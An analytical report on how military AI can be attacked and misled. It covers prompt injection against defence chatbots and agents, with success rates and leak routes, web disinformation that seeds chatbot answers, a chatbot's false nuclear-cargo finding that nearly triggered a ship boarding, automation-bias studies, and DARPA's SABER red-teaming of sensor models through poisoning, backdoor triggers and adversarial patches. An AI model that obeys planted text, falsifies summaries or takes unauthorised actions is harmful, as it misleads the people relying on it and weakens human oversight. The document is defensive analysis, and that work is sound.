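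The most likely harm is a false summary, such as the model reporting 12 working launchers when the documents support 30. If the page only gave a false number, the major could compare it with the maintenance log from the command post. But an injection can make the model leave out the log or attribute the false number to it, so one bad document can corrupt what the major learns from the other eleven.

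Planted text could also cause a leak. The model's input includes whatever the major typed and uploaded, perhaps with a note on which depots her division plans to strike. The attacker needs a way to get that information out, such as a web address that the software opens with the information attached. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which an indirect prompt injection made ChatGPT reveal personal data from a Google Drive account. GenAI.mil's separate environment should make a leak to the outside much harder, but it does less to stop a model from copying the note about depots into a summary that the major then sends to fifty people.

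Even an accurate summary can be more sensitive than its sources. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes an example from an executive at the software company Broadcom, in which an AI uses maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans to work out which units will soon be unready. No single file contains that conclusion, so an attacker who extracted it from the AI would gain more than by stealing any one of the files.

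If the model can use tools, the planted passage can make it take unauthorised actions. An agent might email the division's notes to somebody, or enter the wrong location for the brigade's launchers in a shared database. ExecutiveGov mentions researchers who took over a smart home system this way. The summary on the major's screen could still be correct in every detail, so reading it carefully would not expose the attack.

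Web pages are the easiest place for an attacker to plant text because anyone can publish one, though the attacker cannot be sure that a particular staff will read it. Text in captured papers has to survive scanning, and the attacker has to guess beforehand which papers the defender will capture. An army could reduce that guesswork by deliberately leaving a laptop behind.

### How often injection succeeds

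Published success rates for planted-text attacks vary so much with the task and the number of attempts that no single figure is of much use. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen while attackers planted text for it to read. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a separate coding test, no attack succeeded, even without the safeguards.

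If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 86 percent of cases (1 − 0.822¹⁰), and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The actual figure is much lower, so attacks must have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. The average rate doesn't show this clustering, just as an image detector's average miss rate doesn't show that its misses cluster in neighbouring video frames. A user whose task is among the vulnerable scenarios gets little benefit from the resistance of the others.

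Anthropic has released newer models since, and none of its models is on GenAI.mil. An older comparison covers two of the families that are.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan alongside Claude Opus 4.5. About one attack in eight succeeded on the first attempt against each of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and about nine in ten succeeded within 100 attempts. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, which have since replaced those models. The Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil does not state which version of the model it uses or how often prompt injections succeed against it.

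Laboratory attackers can usually see whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one, but an enemy who plants text on a web page cannot see the military chatbot's output and can rehearse only on public versions of the models. A low success rate may still be enough if the chatbot is widely used. If 10,000 staff summaries draw on the page and the planted text works one time in a hundred, about 100 summaries will be wrong.

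The computer-use test also measures harmful actions by an agent, so it does not show how often planted text would make a model write a false summary, the harm most GenAI.mil users are exposed to.

### The Pravda network

An attacker can influence a model's answers by filling the web with false material for it to repeat, without giving the model any instructions. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites.

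Planted text can reach a model in two ways. Developers may collect it as training data, and in one experiment a few hundred documents were enough to create a crude backdoor. Or the model may retrieve it through a web search while answering a question, in which case the text takes effect as soon as the page appears in the results. The second way matters for GenAI.mil because its version of Gemini checks answers against stored Google search results. The feature is meant to reduce invented answers, but some service members fear it could let in bad data, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

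Measurements of the network's effect differ widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of 450 answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) examined 416 answers from four chatbots and found that only 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to sites linked to the network. A chatbot may cite such a site to dispute its claims rather than endorse them.

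The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. Two thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. This is a fair test of what a chatbot can be led to write, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see false claims.

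Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references they found to "data voids", subjects that reliable publications have barely covered. A search on such a subject may return little besides the network's pages. On this account, the chatbots cited those pages because they lacked better sources, which could happen without anyone grooming them.

That explanation is less reassuring for an intelligence staff than for a member of the public who asks about a major event. Suppose a chatbot repeats 1 percent of false claims on well-covered subjects and 40 percent on obscure ones. If one test question in ten is obscure, its average is about 5 percent. But an analyst who asks which unit holds a particular village, or how badly a strike damaged a depot, is asking mostly obscure questions and could see a rate closer to 40 percent. The enemy may also be the only party publishing anything on those subjects.

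A filter that looks for hidden commands will not help, because these pages contain none. They are ordinary articles that happen to be false.

### What military agents may do

The most dependable defence against injection is to limit what the model can do, because the limit holds even when the model follows the planted instructions. A chatbot with no access to email, for example, cannot send any. The official who wanted GenAI.mil inside an inbox was in effect asking to remove a safeguard, though the hours it would save are a good argument for doing so.

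Current plans would give AI agents access to more sensitive military systems. Google's agents started on unclassified networks, and the Pentagon plans to extend them to classified and top-secret ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). The Agent Network project aims to put agents into command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). With that access, an injection that today corrupts a summary could affect the data used for a strike.

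Army Cyber Command uses AI agents to defend and attack networks, and is gradually giving them more freedom. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described staff watching the agents' work and deciding which tasks still need a human check. He said in October that a person oversees all of it for now, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A record of good work is a sensible basis for trusting an agent with ordinary tasks, but it is poor evidence that the agent can resist injection, because an agent that has never encountered planted text will have a clean record either way.

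Pentagon rules for software developers, in force since 8 September, are stricter on paper. AI-written code must be treated as unverified input, and a person must review and approve any change that affects security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers may not give non-public information to AI tools outside the department's approved systems. The rules cover only software development, so they don't apply to the major's summary.

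The gap is larger for targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets but leaves the attack to a person. They want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful review of each AI-generated target, and logs that people can read. The logs would help investigators find a planted passage after a strike. Review before the strike helps only if the reviewer sees more than the model's account of the evidence.

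Limiting a model's permissions does not prevent it from producing a false summary. A model that can only read and write text can still falsely report that the brigade has 12 launchers.

### Keeping untrusted text apart

Software can mark a document as untrusted and tell the model not to obey anything in it. This helps against careless attacks, but the model still processes the warning and the document together. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

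A stronger design uses two models. One sees only the user's request and plans the steps. The other reads the untrusted documents but has no tools, and can return only the items the plan calls for, such as a date or a number. Ordinary software then tracks where each item came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending the contents of a private file to an unknown address. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, which is a modest loss in exchange for firm control over actions.

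The design protects actions much better than facts. If the plan calls for the number of launchers, planted text can still make the reading model return a false number, such as 12. Summaries are even harder to protect, because they are meant to pass the content of the documents to the user, and rules about permitted uses cannot filter out false statements.

A defender can also choose what the model reads. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from a collection of approved procedures and guidance. An outsider would have to get a false document into that collection, which is much harder than publishing a web page. This method works for recruiting policy but not for captured papers, because the enemy wrote them. The major could at least summarise those papers in a separate session that contains none of her division's plans, so an attacker would have less to steal.

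### Source links and human approval

If each sentence of a summary links to its source, the major can check a surprising claim. If the model attributes the 12 launchers to the maintenance log, the major can follow the link and see that the log doesn't match. Links do little about omissions, because a sentence that the model left out has no link. A Pravda page may also fully support the sentence that links to it, even if the claim is false.

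At two minutes a link, checking a summary with 25 linked sentences takes 50 minutes, and the major might do better to spend that time reading the twelve documents. She will probably check only the three or four claims that matter most or look strange, so an attacker who understands this will aim for a number that looks ordinary.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to judge. If an agent asks the major for permission to email a file to an unfamiliar address, she has a clear reason to refuse. If it asks 200 times a day and 199 of the requests are harmless, she will soon approve them without reading them. The software can reduce this problem by asking only about actions that send information out, change shared records or cannot be undone.

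Units can check an AI agent's report and still save time. One reporting agent, which a Pentagon team built for the World Cup, cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A two-minute comparison with the original message would bring the total to three and a half minutes. Whether anyone makes that comparison depends on how the unit uses the time it saves.

A summary is harder to check than an email before approving it. The major can see where an email is going, but she can't tell from a fluent summary that the evidence behind it is wrong, and she asked for the summary because she had no time to read the evidence. This kind of mistake may also happen without an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system misled the analysts who were meant to judge its output.

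## The Chinese ship US forces nearly boarded: over-trust in an AI-written report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The episode became public on 18 September, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

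The story rests on anonymous sources. Four described the preparations to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying.

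Nobody has reported enemy manipulation. On the public evidence, the chatbot made an ordinary mistake called a hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact. The case is still relevant to manipulation because the same people handle a chatbot's false finding whether or not an enemy caused it.

### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

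Accounts differ on how the intercepted signals reached the chatbot. Hindustan Times says the chatbot drew on government holdings, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied the signals. An analyst who had picked them out would have read at least some of them and might have noticed that none mentioned nuclear components. If the chatbot retrieved them, the analyst may have seen only its answer.

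CNN's sources did not describe what each person had on the screen. The table below is a reconstruction from the order of events.

| Who | What they probably saw | What they probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The chatbot's answer, and the intelligence on the manifest if they opened it | How the chatbot got from the manifest to nuclear components |
| Readers of the report | A finished report in the usual format | That a chatbot had identified the cargo |
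| Commanders planning the interception | The same report | Whether anyone had compared the finding with the manifest |
| Aircrews and the boarding party | Their orders | The intelligence behind the orders |
| Officials who looked again | The report and, presumably, the material behind it | What the ship was really carrying |

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone reading an answer in a chat window can at least see that a chatbot wrote it, but the report that went out was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes the standard report as the kind of document that military officials trust. They have some reason to, because an analyst who writes one by hand normally has to read the sources first.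 A chatbot can produce the same layout and confident sentences in seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone has read the sources.

The mix of sources may also have misled readers, because a finding that draws on both public records and intercepted signals appears to have support from two independent sources. If neither source mentioned nuclear components, neither supported the finding, and the chatbot had only inferred it from the two together. Software that averages radar and camera readings into one score similarly hides a contradiction between them.

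Several people handled the report, but most of them probably could not check it. Suppose an analyst and two later reviewers each have a 70 percent chance of catching an error when they compare the report with the manifest. If all three make the comparison independently, they all miss the error 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. If the two reviewers see only the finished report, and each has a 5 percent chance of noticing something odd, all three miss the error 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 27 percent of the time, which is ten times as often.

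Officials did not discover the error until shortly before the operation, when they looked more closely at the intelligence and found that AI had produced the contents of the report and that the cargo identification was wrong. CNN's sources did not explain what prompted them to look. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship is serious enough that a late review may have been routine, in which case the military can expect the same review next time. Or one official may have happened to ask where the finding came from. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, came earlier.

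CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before but did not say how many. Any count would include only the errors that somebody noticed. This one came to light because it nearly led to an armed confrontation, but a false sentence in a routine report on port traffic would probably have gone unnoticed.

### If an enemy had planted the error

Officials could have exposed the mistake by comparing the report with the intelligence it was supposed to summarise. That comparison would also catch some errors caused by an enemy. If the manifest listed industrial pumps and the report described nuclear components, a reviewer could see the mismatch without knowing whether the chatbot had hallucinated, contained a backdoor, or followed a prompt injection hidden in a web page about the ship.

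Checking the report against its sources fails if the enemy has falsified them. Iran might have welcomed a clash between the United States and China, and a state in that position could forge a manifest or send radio messages for the Americans to intercept. The chatbot would then summarise its sources correctly, and officials who checked the report against them would find no discrepancies. They might become more suspicious if they learned that AI had written it, but a careful human analyst could have drawn the same conclusion from the same forgeries. The officials would need evidence that the enemy had not supplied, such as photographs from the port where the ship was loaded.

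A manifest is also weak evidence that a ship is harmless, because a crew smuggling nuclear components would be unlikely to list them. At most, a manifest full of pumps can show that a report has no basis.

The check that worked in the spring protects against false alarms much better than against false reassurance, which an enemy might also want. If the ship really were carrying weapons parts, its owners would want a report that it was carrying tractors. No aircraft would be launched in response, and nobody would have a reason to look again. If officials re-examined every report that led to a boarding and a random 2 percent of the rest, a planted "tractors" report would escape review 98 times out of 100.

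The enemy can also choose when the error occurs. Officials have less time to question a report that a suspicious ship will reach an Iranian port in three hours than one about a ship that is a week away. Nobody chose when the chatbot would make its mistake, and officials had enough time to find it.

An enemy would also gain more from rehearsing on public chatbots if the analyst's tool resembled them. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, but a former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

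### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

The analyst's acceptance of a wrong answer looks like automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong guidance from a machine, as happened with the ship. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An attacker hiding a vehicle in the desert depends on an error of omission, in which the analyst never looks at that stretch of desert because the detector has marked nothing there.

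The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's advice even though the machine is more reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that with a wrong identification of their own.

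The analyst's psychology may not be the only cause of the ship episode. TechRadar notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. Some officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and an analyst with little faith in the tool may still skip a check to meet a deadline. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are responsible for the result, and an operator who follows them shows no personal bias.

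### What experiments have measured

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

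After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they received advice after their first answer and could then keep or change that answer. The instructions attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

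People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with shallow knowledge of a subject to overestimate how well they understand it.

People could reach the upper end of the curve with little technical knowledge. Knowledge made up a fifth of the background score, and the rest came from how much people had heard about AI and used it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. If the curve holds for military staff, a few weeks of using a chatbot could put them in the most trusting group.

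Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the experiment for a few bonus points. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

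| | Young civilians (2022) | West Point cadets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. This is encouraging, and it counts against a simple version of the complaint by several of CNN's sources that younger analysts trust AI tools too readily. But the experiment included no older officers, so it cannot show whether age makes a difference within the military.

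The study also does not show that military training explains the gap. The civilians got 52 percent of the practice answers right, about what they would get by guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. But they could not adjust for everything that changed between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots became common and their mistakes well known, and they say they have not proved the cause.

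The 44.4 percent figure for algorithm aversion is probably misleading. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions contained AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included it. The table covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The finding that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice is therefore much less secure than it looks.

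The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, since it is normally sensible to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An attack can create the same situation in the field, because even an excellent test record only shows how a system performed before the enemy interfered with it. The standard format of the intelligence report about the ship may have increased the officers' trust in a similar way.

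The participants could also see the aircraft, an advantage those officers lacked. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the picture. A commander who receives a finished report without the sources is in much the same position as a participant in those rounds, and the 8.3 percent figure does not apply to that situation.

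The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore does not show how often an operator would overlook a vehicle that the software had missed.

Reliability can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Staff who have read a thousand good summaries have less reason to check the next one. An enemy able to corrupt a system could exploit this trust by waiting until an important day to do so.

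### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Crews can also learn to over-trust a machine through training and their unit's routine use of it. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies approaching objects and can engage them with very little human input. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18. The two accidents killed three airmen.

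Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in automated tracking and in the identification friend or foe system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off the chain of failures. The units' practice was to default to the automated settings, which made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

Kahn examined Patriot again with Probasco and Kinoshita in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They compared it with the Navy's Aegis, which uses similar technology to do similar work at sea. The Army's training and routines encouraged Patriot crews to rely on automatic operation, while the Navy put more emphasis on officers choosing how much to automate in each situation.

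A default matters most when the crew is unsure and time is short. In automatic operation, the system launches unless the crew intervenes, while in manual operation it launches only if the crew acts. Suppose that crews fail to resolve 100 tracks in time and leave the system as it is. If 98 of the tracks are missiles and two are friendly aircraft, the automatic default shoots down two friendly aircraft, while the manual default lets 98 missiles through. If 98 are friendly aircraft and two are missiles, the automatic default shoots down 98 friendly aircraft. The right setting depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft, so the setting crews got used to in one war may be wrong in the next.

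An enemy who learns the system's default also learns which kind of false track can take effect without a person agreeing to it. Putting someone nominally in charge does not remove this weakness if their usual role is to let the machine proceed.

The Navy's approach can also fail. The crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, overruled a correct identification, and that error killed far more people than the two wrong identifications that Patriot crews accepted.

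### How much protection a human in the loop gives

Companies and officials often answer concerns about military AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In the ship episode, people took part at every stage. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, others read it, and commanders planned the operation. The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify what the person can see, how long they have, or whether they are free to refuse. One of CNN's sources, who knew the current policy, saw "no real guidance" on how such a person would keep civilians or friendly troops from being killed, according to Outlook India.

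Time is the most obvious limit on checking an AI's output, but more time helps only if somebody uses it to look at the evidence. A Patriot crew may have seconds, and the cadets had at most 10 for their first answer. Preparing aircraft and a boarding party takes much longer, yet the false report went undetected until shortly before the operation.

The volume of work is a second limit. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or about 342 a day. If properly reviewing the evidence for one target took half an hour, a day's targets would take 171 hours, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. The thousand or more targets of the first 24 hours would require at least 63 people, though planners had presumably examined many of those before the war. A large military could find that many analysts, but much of Maven's appeal is that it saves staff, and a commander who has just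 cut those posts may not want to restore some of them for checking. These estimates also leave out the candidates that analysts rejected.

Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional, according to The Decoder. US Central Command reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but it remains unclear whether this included vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Even if that is right, the pressure to save time grows later in a campaign, as analysts use up the targets they prepared in advance.

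Lack of access to the evidence was the most important limit in the ship case. A reviewer who has only the report can check its grammar, its logic and its consistency with other reports, but all of these can be perfect when the central fact is false. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the officer who has to act on a report often lacks permission to see the intercepted signals behind it. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the officer then has to trust an interpretation of the signals, which in this case came from a chatbot, without being able to check it.

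The officer may not know what checking to expect. Hindustan Times reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output. Two people may have read the sources for a report from one headquarters while nobody read them for a report from another, and both reports could arrive in the same format.

Human review is still useful, since it prevented the boarding in the end. The officials who looked again had time, a specific question and, presumably, access to the underlying material. Earlier readers probably lacked at least one of these. Requiring human approval is therefore a much weaker safeguard than requiring approval from someone who has examined the evidence.

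### Why armies use these systems anyway

People also make mistakes, and they are much slower than AI. In 2017 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, had a human team and a computer each search commercial satellite pictures for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. Both found 90 percent of the sites, according to Fortune (2023), which draws on a book by the Stanford professor Amy Zegart. The computer took 42 minutes, while the people took 56 hours, long enough for a mobile launcher to move many times.

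The reported result does not include how many false sites each side marked. It also predates current decoys and patches, and nothing in the account suggests that an enemy was trying to fool either side. The result supports using AI to search large areas in normal conditions, which is a considerable benefit, but it is little evidence of how well AI performs under attack.

The report on the ship could still have been wrong without the chatbot. A tired analyst could have misread a technical term in the manifest and put the same false claim into the same format. The cadets were about as willing to change an answer on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's. The chatbot added speed, and one of CNN's sources remarked that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

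Human review can also make results worse. Let a be the share of cases in which the software is right, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. When there are only two possible answers, the accuracy after review is

a + (1 − a)c − ar

If a system is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors (c = 0.5) but wrongly overrules a fifth of its correct answers (r = 0.2) lowers accuracy to 78.5 percent. The corrections add 2.5 percentage points, and the wrong reversals subtract 19. At these rates, review improves accuracy only when the system is right less than c / (c + r) = 71 percent of the time.

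This formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. A military may accept many wrongly delayed boardings to avoid one unnecessary clash with China. It could also let the reviewer pause an operation and ask for more evidence, rather than choose the opposite answer immediately.

The balance changes when an enemy interferes. If an attack lowers the software's accuracy to 20 percent, the same reviewer raises it to 56 percent. That assumes the reviewer still corrects half of the errors, which requires evidence free of enemy tampering. If the enemy has also forged the documents and the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, accuracy rises to just 24 percent.

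## DARPA's SABER programme: attacking military AI to find its weaknesses

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often an enemy could cause a military AI system to make errors in the field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding an attempt to measure this through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). SABER is assembling a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The programme's web page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "largely unknown".

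The main reason for the programme is the gap between laboratory demonstrations and real operations. DARPA's solicitation for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published success rates as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice, because laboratory researchers usually skip the problems of obtaining the model and delivering the attack.

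DARPA also claims that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. It was arguing for a new programme, but the public trials support the claim. RAND's Jeep and Du's cars were tested outdoors, but both teams knew the detectors from the start and no opponent was trying to stop them. Russia used its striped trucks in a real war, but there is no public record of how recognition software responded to them.

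An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), concentrated on defences. It produced shared tools for researchers, including Armory, software that tests attacks and defences against each other under repeatable conditions. It also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences. These tools mostly work on stored images, video and sound. GARD did not establish whether an enemy could get an attack into a working military vehicle and change the outcome of its mission.

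### Two robots to attack

SABER's red team has two targets, a ground vehicle and a drone with rotors. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented the plan to possible bidders in March 2025. The table combines information from his briefing and the solicitation.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself over rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
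| Sensors | Cameras and lidar, and probably thermal cameras, radar and satellite positioning | Colour camera, and probably a thermal camera |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Movement | Mostly along predictable paths | In any direction |

In a question to DARPA, one bidder identified the ground vehicle's software as RACER, DARPA's system for driving off-road, and DARPA's answer did not dispute this. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes RACER as a set of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that engineers can install on different vehicles. DARPA announced on 14 January 2026 that RACER had completed its final tests and was ready for military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). If RACER is SABER's target, DARPA declared it ready before the red team started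 work.

Companies supply the red team's methods, one of them combines these into a toolkit, and a government team plans and carries out the attacks. The attacks can be physical, computed, electronic or through a computer network, but they must act on the AI. The red team may break into the vehicle's computer to copy the model, or falsify a sensor's data so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it is not allowed to seize the steering directly. An enemy would have no such restriction, so SABER can measure only the part of the risk that AI adds.

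Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere:

| Part of the system | What the red team might do |
|---|---|
| Surroundings, while sensors collect training data | Stage scenes that poison the data |
| Sensors | Manipulate them directly |
| Link from sensors to database | Corrupt the data on its way |
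| Database | Break in and poison the stored data |
| Model in development | Alter the model itself |
| Data entering the finished model | Degrade it |
| Finished model | Question it to copy it or reconstruct its training data |
| Surroundings, during a mission | Place an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger |

Bastian thinks earlier work focused too much on the model and too little on everything around it, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. SABER still leaves out large parts of military AI, including language models. It covers models that interpret sensor data, so its results will not show how well GenAI.mil resists planted text.

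### How much the red team knows

Under the solicitation, the red team gets no access in advance, such as passwords, a copy of the model or a backdoor installed in a sensor. But in its later *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA promises experiments with four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box", which appears to mean that the attacker cannot even query the model. The two documents are compatible if the red team has to steal the model to reach the white-box level, or if DARPA hands over more information for certain runs.

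Comparing attackers with different levels of knowledge about the model could be one of the most useful parts of SABER. When RAND compared five attackers on small, publicly available images, the one with an exact copy of the model did only ten percentage points better than the one with no inside knowledge. Repeating the comparison on a moving vehicle would show more directly how much an army gains by keeping its model secret.

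DARPA will also test poisoned training data, but it does not guarantee that the defenders will train on the data the red team plants. A real attacker would face the same uncertainty.

### Following one assessment

DARPA has not published an account of a completed assessment, but Bastian's briefing describes a cycle in which the red team gathers information about the system, selects methods, attacks, and uses the results to improve its next attempt. A hypothetical attack on the ground vehicle shows how this could work.

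The red team first chooses the effect it wants on the mission, delaying a supply vehicle on a forest track. It knows the sensor types and has a general description of the software, but does not have the model's parameters. Poisoning the database might do lasting damage, but the team would have to break in and then wait for the defenders to retrain the model. The team instead chooses a printed sheet that makes a clear track look blocked, because this is quicker.

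The sheet affects only the cameras. The lidar will still measure flat ground, and the vehicle may keep going if its software gives the lidar more weight. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider several sensors, so the team rehearses against a substitute system with both cameras and lidar. It finds that the cameras' error is enough to slow the vehicle at some angles.

In the field, the team alternates runs with and without the sheet so that changes in light and weather affect both sets about equally. It also does some runs with a blank sheet of the same size, because an unfamiliar object might slow the vehicle whatever is printed on it. If the vehicle averages 20 km/h with no sheet, 19 km/h with the blank one and 16 km/h with the computed pattern, the pattern accounts for 3 of the 4 km/h lost.

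The report would give these speeds along with the number of runs, the conditions, the team's level of access, the time and money the team spent, and what the vehicle's supervisor did. DARPA intends to take into account the effect on a "human on-the-loop", a person who watches an autonomous system and can step in, and to experiment with how noticeable the attacks are. If the supervisor sees the sheet and steers round it within seconds, the attack has achieved little. The red team shares its findings with the defenders, but SABER does not pay for fixing the weaknesses.

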